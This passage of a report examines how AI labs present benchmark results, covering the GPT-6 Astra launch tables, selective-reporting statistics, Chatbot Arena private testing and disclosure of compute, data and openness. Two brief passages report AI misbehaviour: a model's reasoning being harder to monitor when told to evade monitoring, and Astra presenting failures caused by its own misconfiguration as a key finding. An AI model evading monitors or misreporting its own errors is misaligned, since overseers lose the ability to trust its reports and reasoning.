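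OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because settings often keep changing until the last days before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They pointed out that a lab can quickly rerun a test under different conditions to get a better score, and that the system card doesn't give the number of questions in the internal hallucination test.

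The reversals look more like the result of a rushed launch than a plan to deceive, but OpenAI could have removed the doubt by publishing a dated list of corrections. Chen wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

OpenAI's translated pages may preserve part of an earlier draft. About a week after the launch, the Dutch page still had a row for FrontierMath's easier problems, Tiers 1 to 3, that the English page lacks. The row lists five scores for six models, so one cell must be blank. Astra's column comes first, but the highest score, 90.2%, is the second one listed, so Astra can't be in the lead. But the Dutch page also has no score for Astra on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where the English page shows Astra's largest loss. If the Dutch table is older, OpenAI removed one row that Astra didn't win and filled in Astra's score in another that Astra lost badly.

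### What the footnotes disclose

Some of OpenAI's footnotes make the comparison fairer to its competitors. The Fable scores on ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym come from Claude Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Astra still scores higher on both benchmarks, and readers know that its lead isn't due to refusals by Fable's filters.

Another footnote corrects a comparison that makes Astra's progress look larger than it is. On OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%. OpenAI explains that a 300-turn limit held Sol back, that customers using its maximum setting wouldn't face this limit, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. With the higher figure, Astra's score is about 3.4 times Sol's instead of 7.1 times. OpenAI gave Forlini a different reason for going back to 5.5%, saying that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level Sol's customers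 couldn't buy. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, but the page does give both scores.

Other footnotes disclose a difference without showing how much it matters. OpenAI removed ExploitGym's six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol and says this had little effect, but it doesn't mention removing the limit for Claude. It also gave Astra extra instructions for FrontierCode, such as avoiding unnecessary test files and following the conventions of the existing code. OpenAI says it didn't optimise these instructions for the benchmark, and Astra still scores slightly below Fable 5 in both FrontierCode rows. On BenchCAD, Claude's scores include three changes that Anthropic made to the test, and readers have to open Anthropic's system card to find out what they were.

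OpenAI also discloses some bad news in the main text. It reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the model was told to evade monitoring.

### Three rows rebuilt

The table below repeats three of OpenAI's rows, but it takes every model's ARC-AGI-3 score from the same harness, adds a column of Muse Spark data and fills in one blank cell. A dash means there is still no comparable score.

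| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | DeepSWE v1.1 (standard error 2 to 4 points) | Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 74.1% | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 72.7% | 65.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 67.4% | 70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 69.9% | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 73.7% | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 73.8% | 61.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 75.4% (Meta's own run, in a mode not yet on sale) | – |

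Astra wins two of these rows in OpenAI's version and one in the rebuilt version. It still wins easily on ARC-AGI-3, but its lead over Opus 5 shrinks from 69.7 points to 32.5. On DeepSWE, it goes from first place to being one of five models whose scores are too close to rank. On the Coding Agent Index, it drops from third to fourth, behind all three Claude models.

These rows have some of the clearest problems in the table, so the other 37 might not change as much. Correcting these rows required no new tests, because ARC Prize published the 62.7% on launch day and Meta's score was a day old.

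## How far does selective reporting mislead readers?

Outsiders who rerun the tests can mostly reproduce the scores in announcements, but accurate scores can still mislead readers about which model is better. When Google announced its PaLM model in 2022, it claimed that PaLM outperformed all publicly available models on many language tasks. PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU, against 65% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. But the OpenAI model was much better at coding and mathematics, and Chan reports that people now generally consider it the better model for most uses.

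### Do the scores hold up?

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the published scores. Seven of those published scores came from the labs. Mistral hadn't reported one, so Epoch used another tester's result, which Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error | p-value |
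|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large (third-party score) | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

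Epoch divided each gap by its standard error to calculate a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. For GPT-5, the gap is 1.2/2.2 = 0.55 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large 59% of the time. No gap came close to Epoch's threshold for significance, a p-value below 5%. Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

However, this test can detect only large exaggerations. With standard errors between 2.0 and 3.2 points, a gap has to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant, so a lab that added two points to every score would pass. The standard errors may also be too large for this comparison. They are about the size expected from chance in which 198 questions were included in GPQA Diamond, but Epoch and the labs presumably used the same questions, so most of that variation should cancel out when their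 scores are compared.

Six of the seven scores that labs reported themselves are higher than Epoch's. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six would be above about one time in 16. The average gap for the seven is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0. This is weak evidence that labs report slightly high scores. That could happen without cheating, because a lab knows which prompts and settings suit its model and may publish the best of several runs.

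The check covers one benchmark and one model per lab, and its newest models date from 2025. It also doesn't test the rest of an announcement, so Llama 4 Maverick passed even though Meta's announcement advertised an LMArena rank earned by a different version of the model.

### How many wins can chance supply?

If a lab tests its model and an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, its model has an even chance of leading on each one. Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns of wins and losses, 137,980 have seven wins or fewer, so the chance of at least eight wins is 1 − 137,980/1,048,576, or about 87%. The lab can therefore usually fill an eight-row table with wins over an equally good model.

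If the lab publishes its eight best results, the average lead will be about 0.93 times the standard error of the score gap, or about 2.5 points on benchmarks with 400 questions and scores a little above 80%.

This calculation assumes that there are no ties, that the lab has both models' scores on all 20 benchmarks, and that the benchmarks are independent. But real benchmarks overlap. A model that is unusually good at programming will tend to win several coding tests, so the gaps between the two models are correlated across benchmarks. In the extreme case where all 20 benchmarks measure the same thing, the lab's model wins all of them or none.

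| Situation | Chance of at least 8 wins in 20 |
|---|---|
| Equally good models, independent benchmarks | 87% |
| Equally good models, gaps correlated at 0.5 | 62% |
| Equally good models, gaps perfectly correlated | 50% |
| Lab's model wins each benchmark 40% of the time, independent | 58% |
| Lab's model wins each benchmark 30% of the time, independent | 23% |

If the gaps are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, every number of wins from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so the chance of eight or more is 13/21. Correlation makes it harder to fill a table by selecting wins, but it also makes lopsided results more common, raising the chance of 16 or more wins from 0.6% to 24%. A lab could therefore look dominant by luck even if it published all 20 results.

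The fourth row is probably the most worrying, because a model that loses on three out of five benchmarks still has a better than even chance of winning on eight.

Selective reporting may explain a few narrow leads in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tables, but it is unlikely to explain the whole record. Astra leads in 21 of the 27 rows that include a rival's score, and those rows have two or three rivals on average. A model no better than its rivals would come first in about a quarter to a third of such tests, so OpenAI would have needed some 60 to 80 tests to find 21 wins. It would also have had to leave out dozens of losses, many of them on public benchmarks that outsiders could run.

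### The best of 27 variants

A lab can also select among versions of its own model. If it tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation measures the chance variation in one variant's score, so noisier tests inflate the published score more.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Users of the site vote between two anonymous answers in "battles". The researchers combined several sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. To find the private variants, they collected random battles from January to March 2025 and identified the models behind the aliases. Google had ten variants, and Meta had another 16 on the site's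 separate ranking for images. They found no private variants from academic labs.

An Arena score works like a chess rating. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles and an 11-point lead means winning 51.6%.

Singh and colleagues tried the method themselves. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the site the entries were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Then they submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. They also ran a simulation, but the paper's two figures for the benefit can't both be right. It reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 from testing 20.

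Arena, as the company behind the site now calls itself, disputed much of this. It objected that the simulation's result depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the identical entries' scores were within each other's margins of error.

Arena is right about the margins, but a lab still gains a consistent advantage from random noise if it can discard the lower of two scores from equally good models. Arena's figure for the bias is much more plausible than 100 points. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating after *n* votes is about 347/√*n*, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good variants should then score about 14 points too high (2.25 standard errors).

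The bias is largest at launch, when the lab writes its announcement, although Arena also argued that it quickly disappears as users cast new votes on the published model. At the time, Arena listed a model once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. By the formula above, the score of the best of 27 equally good variants would then be about 16 points too high. If Arena pooled old and new votes, another 2,000 would only halve the error.

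The company promised that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, a model's score would be marked "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. This rule would have applied to Meta, which tested 27 variants, but not to Google, which tested ten.

If the variants differ in quality, choosing the best one is ordinary product development, and Arena sees helping labs do this as part of its job. The score is then fair as long as the lab releases the variant that received it. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they showed that Meta could have picked a lucky result, but not that it did.

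The two sides also disagree about access. Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state in a future version of the policy that all providers may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording wasn't clear. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena replied that Cohere had tested nine models before release in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

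Private testing lets a lab collect data as well as choose which score to publish. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but not how many points a lab would gain on the real leaderboard.

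### What happened in research papers

Similar problems are better documented in academic research, where outsiders have more detail to work with. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. Conventional numerical methods can already solve these equations, so a new method is useful only if it is faster at the same accuracy.

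Of 82 papers that compared machine learning with conventional methods, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed them. McGreivy and Hakim checked whether these 76 compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the conventional method was efficient. Sixty papers (79%) failed at least one of these tests. A common mistake was to compare a fast but rough machine-learning solution with a slow and very precise conventional one, even though the conventional method also runs much faster at lower precision.

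They then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the conventional method did better in seven. One paper had reported that its method was 24 times faster, but against the stronger baseline it was ten times slower. Another method's speedup fell from 1,000 times to seven times. The papers that passed both tests tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim also checked whether unfavorable results were going unreported. Of 60 papers on a related technique that researchers know to be slower than conventional methods, only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform conventional methods. This resembles a lab leaving out a benchmark it would lose, and because the technique is known to be slower, the missing comparisons would probably have been unfavorable.

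The 79% figure isn't a reliable estimate for release announcements. McGreivy and Hakim did the grading themselves, in one narrow field where many machine-learning researchers didn't know the best conventional methods. Nobody was selling those methods, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each have an incentive to correct a table that makes their own model look bad. The review does show that even researchers with no product to sell can choose weak comparisons often enough to distort a whole literature.

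Small gains can mislead too. Many papers use one language model to grade another's answers, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimates how large a difference this method can detect. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 open-ended questions, it found that two models must differ by about 0.54 points, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 5, before one grader can reliably tell them apart on the full set. The paper also collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and none reached 0.54.

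Adding questions barely helps, because a judge may have a taste for one model's style. In Anand's formula, the error variance includes these two terms:

σ²(model × question)/number of questions + σ²(model × judge)/number of judges

Adding questions shrinks only the first term. If the judge scores long answers higher, it will keep doing so however many questions are added, and only adding judges can average out that bias.

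Anand's result means that one such comparison can't distinguish the 17 improvements from noise, though they may still be real. He used his own judges and mostly a generic grading scheme. When he used MT-Bench's official scheme on 33 questions, the detectable difference fell from 0.61 to 0.56, still more than three times the median gain. Asking the judge which of two answers is better was much more reliable than asking for a grade, but a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median gain in 53 published comparisons of that kind was 7.0 points, so a paper that didn't balance the order could have produced a typical gain from the order alone.

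These comparisons come from 227 papers that used AI judges to compare systems. Only about a fifth of the papers reported whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. Release announcements now also include AI-judged tests, and a small lead on one of them deserves the same doubt.

### Launch claims and outside tests in autumn 2026

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the world's most intelligent model and the best for software engineering. Epoch AI supports the first claim but not the second. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index, but scored 164 on the software part, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

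The original announcement also says Astra handles demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the grading criteria, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

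Judgement was one of the weak points. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. But making basic charts was removed from the test because the models were good enough at it. Epoch now partly automates this job, since Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try.

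In November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol under the heading "A new standard for professional work". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six new-generation models Epoch tested on its work tasks met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

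*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same two models differently. On its 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. If each task is graded pass or fail, the standard error of that 2.9-point gap is nearly 4 points, so the lead could easily be chance.

| Test | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
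|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1** | | |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version in OpenAI's launch table | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, new version of 9 September | 53 | 53 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 |
| Epoch's work tasks, October | 65% | 65% |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2** | | |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, November | 62 | 65 |
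| GDPx | 19.3% | 16.4% |
| Epoch's work tasks, November | 65% | 82% |

These results don't show a single winner. Each lab could quote an independent test that ranks its model first or tied for first, and a reader who saw only that test would think an outsider had settled which model is best. Outside testers also choose what to count. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out the three fields where safety filters sometimes block a model, and they think either ranking could be called correct.

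Cost claims can mislead readers more than scores. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 as cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The price per token did fall by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes per task at the setting that earned its top score on the Artificial Analysis index. It also produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model. The average task cost $26.54, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1 in September. The index or the effort level may have changed between the two measurements, but a customer who expected the lower price to mean a lower bill could have ended up paying more.

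### How readers respond

There is little direct evidence on whether favourable comparison tables change what people believe or buy. In covering GPT-6 Astra, a few journalists and newsletter writers used both OpenAI's results and other evidence. On launch day, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Astra was "cleanly beating Fable 5.1 on many metrics", and gave its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 as an example. OpenAI's table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5.1, so it couldn't support that comparison. But the writers had also tried Astra on their own engineering work and based much of their praise on that.

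The trade magazine R&D World reported the less flattering Artificial Analysis score, which put GPT-6 Astra five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's table included 17 scores for Fable 5.1, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a guide for business buyers published five days after the launch, said that neither company had compared its new model directly with the other's. The guide made this mistake even though it was properly sceptical of the labs and relied on independent tests.

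Independent figures can also mislead. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a French comparison from 9 September, said that every other comparison reported a 66 to 61 win for Anthropic from an outdated version of the Artificial Analysis index. The two models were tied in the current version. The once-correct score became misleading in about a week, and this time the mistake favoured the lab that hadn't made the announcement.

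There is even less evidence for claims about investors. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. Reiter thinks a high leaderboard position is worth real money, and says a journalist told him the media want numbers that are easy to interpret. Both claims are plausible, but neither writer measured the effect or named an investor who had lost money by trusting a score. A better study might show buyers the same announcement with and without the rival models it left out, and ask which model they would choose.

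### The case that the harm is small

The specific claims in announcements are usually accurate, as Chan argued and Epoch's check broadly supports. A careful reader can also find much of what the headline leaves out. OpenAI's own table listed three Claude models above Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, and its footnotes explained many of the test settings.

Readers who can wait a few days can use independent results instead of relying on the lab. The analyst firm Signal65 tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September, one day after its release. *Claude Fable 5.1 on Signal65 PINNACLE* (Shrout, 2026) reports that the model made 42% fewer weighted errors than Claude Opus 5 but cost $2.46 per correct task, more than any other model that beat the firm's baseline. ARC Prize published Astra's lower ARC-AGI-3 score on launch day, and Artificial Analysis had results from its new index within a week.

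Choosing the wrong model because of selective reporting may also do little harm. Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same price per token and similar overall scores, so a developer who picked the slightly weaker one lost little and could usually switch later. Labs are often most tempted to pick favorable benchmarks when models are this close, which is also when a developer's choice between them matters least.

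This argument is strong for large buyers who test models on their own work before they commit. It is weaker for people who read only the headline or who sign a long contract in launch week. Even a patient buyer can't check the internal benchmarks, because outside testers can't run them. Models with similar scores can also differ in what they cost to use. On the September index, Fable 5.1 cost more than twice as much per task as Astra, although their token prices were identical.

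Selective reporting probably does little harm to most individual choices between leading models, but more to judgements about which lab is ahead and by how much. Those judgements depend on margins, and selection distorts margins more easily than it reverses a clear ranking. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3 table used year-old GPT-4 scores, which inflated the margins, but the ranking was probably still right.

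## What do labs leave out about size, training, openness and safety tests?

Labs rarely publish the size of their leading models or how much computation they used to train them, and they describe the training data only in general terms. GPT-6 Astra's system card is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards* (2026), but only two short paragraphs explain how OpenAI made the model. OpenAI used "diverse datasets", filtered them to reduce personal information, and taught the model to reason through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results. Both paragraphs are general enough to describe almost any OpenAI model, and the first begins "Like OpenAI's other models".

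Readers can often find a missing benchmark score in another source, but usually not a model's size or training data, because only the lab has that information.

### Size and computation

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. If a lab doesn't publish this number, readers can't tell whether a higher score came from a better method or just from a bigger model. Suppose two labs announce the same score, one with a model of 100 billion parameters and the other with 500 billion. The smaller model needs about a fifth of the computation for each token, so its lab has probably made the more impressive advance, but the two results look equally good if neither lab publishes its model's size.

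Customers who rent a model through an API can manage without the parameter count, since they know the price and can measure the speed. The total can also mislead, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, so a fair comparison needs both numbers.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. For the main phase, when the model learns to predict text, a common approximation is

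compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. (For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula takes the smaller number.)

Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that labs should publish their compute figures first. AI improves because labs use more compute and because researchers find better methods. If most progress comes from compute, the time it takes to build chip factories, data centres and power grids will limit the pace. If better methods matter more, progress could speed up much faster. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* makes a similar case and adds that compute figures would help forecast new abilities.

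Outsiders try to estimate the missing figures. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates developers' reported numbers from Epoch AI's estimates. Ritchie warns that the estimates can be off by a factor of 30, so if the estimate is 10²⁶ operations, the true number could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. No model on her timeline of leading models has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even an estimate.

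### Training data, licences and safety results

Without information about the training data, readers can't judge whether it included the test questions. Without releasing any of the data, a lab can check this by searching it for long strings of words from each question. It can then report how many questions matched and what the model scored on the rest. OpenAI published such a comparison for GPT-3 in 2020.

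Even the dates of the training data help readers judge whether a model could have trained on a benchmark. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires, states that the newest data dates from no later than 6 August 2026, four weeks before the launch. The training data could therefore have included a benchmark published in July. But OpenAI's own web crawler stopped collecting data for the model in about May. It probably missed many of the newest software vulnerabilities in OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, which were all at most three months old, so the model is somewhat less likely to have trained on them.

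A model's licence determines who may study, change or reuse it. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. It also gives no rights to developers based in the European Union, although people there may use products that others build with the model. A European researcher who read only that Llama 4 was "open" would not know about this restriction.

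If a lab leaves out safety results, readers can't tell whether a more capable model is also more dangerous, or whether the lab checked before releasing it. Customers can test a model's coding ability in an afternoon, but few could safely test whether it helps people make biological weapons.

### Thirteen companies and 100 indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are large, general models that people can adapt to many tasks. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and compute; 30 cover the model and its tests; and 36 cover its distribution and use.

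Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then object or supply more information, and their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

| Company | Model scored in 2025 | 2024 score | 2025 score |
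|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | – | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | – | 14 |
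| xAI | Grok 3 | – | 14 |

The average Index score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the earlier progress has deteriorated. But most of the drop occurred because the list of companies changed. The nine companies in both editions fell about 6 points, from an average of 55.3 to 49.2. The five that left had averaged about 63, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

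Even the 6-point drop is hard to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators. Of the 100 indicators, only 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 were revised, split or merged versions of old ones. The researchers deliberately made some indicators stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point with any clear description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

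The models changed too. Mistral lost 37 points, the most of any company, partly because its 2024 score was for a model with downloadable weights and its 2025 score was for a closed one. Mistral and Anthropic also prepared their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25.

Companies that stopped answering a question they had answered before are better evidence of growing secrecy. AI21 Labs disclosed using 1.2 trillion tokens of training data in 2024, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, but later stopped naming one.

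Another of the researchers' examples is less convincing. Meta had previously disclosed that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and the total chip time, 7.38 million hours, but not the number of chips. Total chip time is more useful for estimating compute than a chip count without a duration.

Some indicators defeated nearly everyone:

| Information | Companies that disclose it, out of 13 |
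|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, published with the model | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Compute for the final training run | 2 (IBM and Writer) |
| Cost of building the model | 2 (IBM and Writer) |
| Sources of licensed training data | 1 (IBM) |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

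The first and last rows matter most for comparisons between models. Twelve companies published scores, and none disclosed how many test questions were in the training data.

Labs also need to say what a single cost or compute figure covers. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, of which only $2 million went on the final pretraining run. A lab that reported only the final run would make such a project appear to cost a fifth of its estimated total.

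Wan and colleagues argue that the wide range of scores reflects companies' choices, since companies can be very open but aren't required to disclose anything. IBM earned all 34 points for data, compute and other resources. But it had less to lose than OpenAI or Google, because it wasn't selling one of the world's best models. Its business customers also have more reason than ordinary users to ask about training data. IBM's score shows that a company can collect and publish this information, but it is weak evidence of how much a leading lab would lose by doing so.

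The December 2025 edition is still the latest. Its authors expected the EU's training-data form to raise scores in the next one.

### What the newest flagships disclose

In 2020, OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters), training compute and main datasets. Its GPT-4 report of March 2023 was about a hundred pages long but omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important one at the time. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (October 2023), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford used OpenAI as an example of the industry's growing secrecy.

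OpenAI has disclosed a little more about GPT-6 Astra, mostly in the EU form:

| Subject | What OpenAI disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | More than 100,000 GPUs (AI chips) in Texas | Type of chip and length of training |
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | An upper limit |
| Images | More than 1 billion | An upper limit |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | An upper limit |
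| Public datasets | Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages | Names of the other datasets |
| Websites crawled | Types of site, such as patent and academic archives | Names of any sites |
| AI-generated data | Made partly with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Amounts, and names of the other models |

The GPU figure from Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* allows only a very rough estimate of training compute, though it sounds precise. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and training uses 40% of that. A month on 100,000 chips comes to about 10²⁶ operations, and four months to 4 × 10²⁶. If the chips are two and a half times faster, four months comes to 10²⁷. All three estimates fit what OpenAI disclosed.

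The data ranges are the highest options on the form, so a lab that used 11 trillion tokens would tick the same box as one that used 100 trillion. On the question of whether it has commercial licences from rights holders, OpenAI chose "other" instead of "yes" or "no" and described broad partnerships without naming a partner.

The form is still an improvement. OpenAI earned only about one of the Index's 12 points for data acquisition in 2025, and its answers on the form about its crawler and AI-generated data could now earn it a few more. Far more people read the announcement and the system card, which don't include these details.

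The other leading labs don't publish training compute either, judging by Ritchie's timeline. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight flagship, such as DeepSeek's, can count its parameters. But outsiders have to guess a closed model's size from its price, which also depends on the lab's profit margin.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released the perplexity of its models after the first phase of training, a figure that labs normally keep private. Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought it was a better basis for controlling the pace of AI than compute alone, because labs are also learning to get more out of the same compute. But readers need both perplexity and compute to separate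 better methods from greater scale, and OpenAI has still not disclosed its compute.

### What "open" means

In release announcements, "open" usually means that people can download the model's weights. They can then run the model on their own computers, adapt it and keep using it after the lab withdraws it. But the weights don't show how the lab made the model or what data it used.

The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the 1990s, published a definition for AI in October 2024. An open-source AI system must come with three things:

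- its weights
- the complete code for training and running it
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The licence must also let anyone use, study, change and share the system for any purpose.

The definition doesn't require the data itself. Supporters of this compromise point out that a hospital can't publish patient records, so a stricter rule would exclude every medical model trained on them. Critics reply that a description of the data isn't enough to study a model properly. They are right at least about contamination, since checking for test questions in the training data requires searching the data itself.

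The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues published in 2024, has three classes of openness. The lowest class requires the final weights and the architecture under open licences, as well as a technical report, test results, a model card and a description of the data. The middle class adds the code for training, running and testing the model. The highest adds the training data and a research paper, among other things.

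Many well-known "open" models fall short of both standards. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse graded more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including data, code, documentation and licence. They found that many models that companies called open source were "open weight at best", and that companies most often withheld information about training data. They called this "open-washing", by analogy with greenwashing.

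Little had changed by 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data information the Open Source Initiative asks for. The report lists ten points as the Initiative's definition of open source AI, but they come from its older definition for software, which doesn't mention data. Llama 4 probably doesn't qualify for even the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework, because its licence is restrictive and Meta published no technical report for it.

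Some developers release everything. Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for publishing a model's weights, data and training code. The Swiss model Apertus 70B came first in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act. Apertus got 38 of 42 points, while the average was 26.9 and the lowest score was 18. Its developers designed it with the Act in mind, which probably raised its score.

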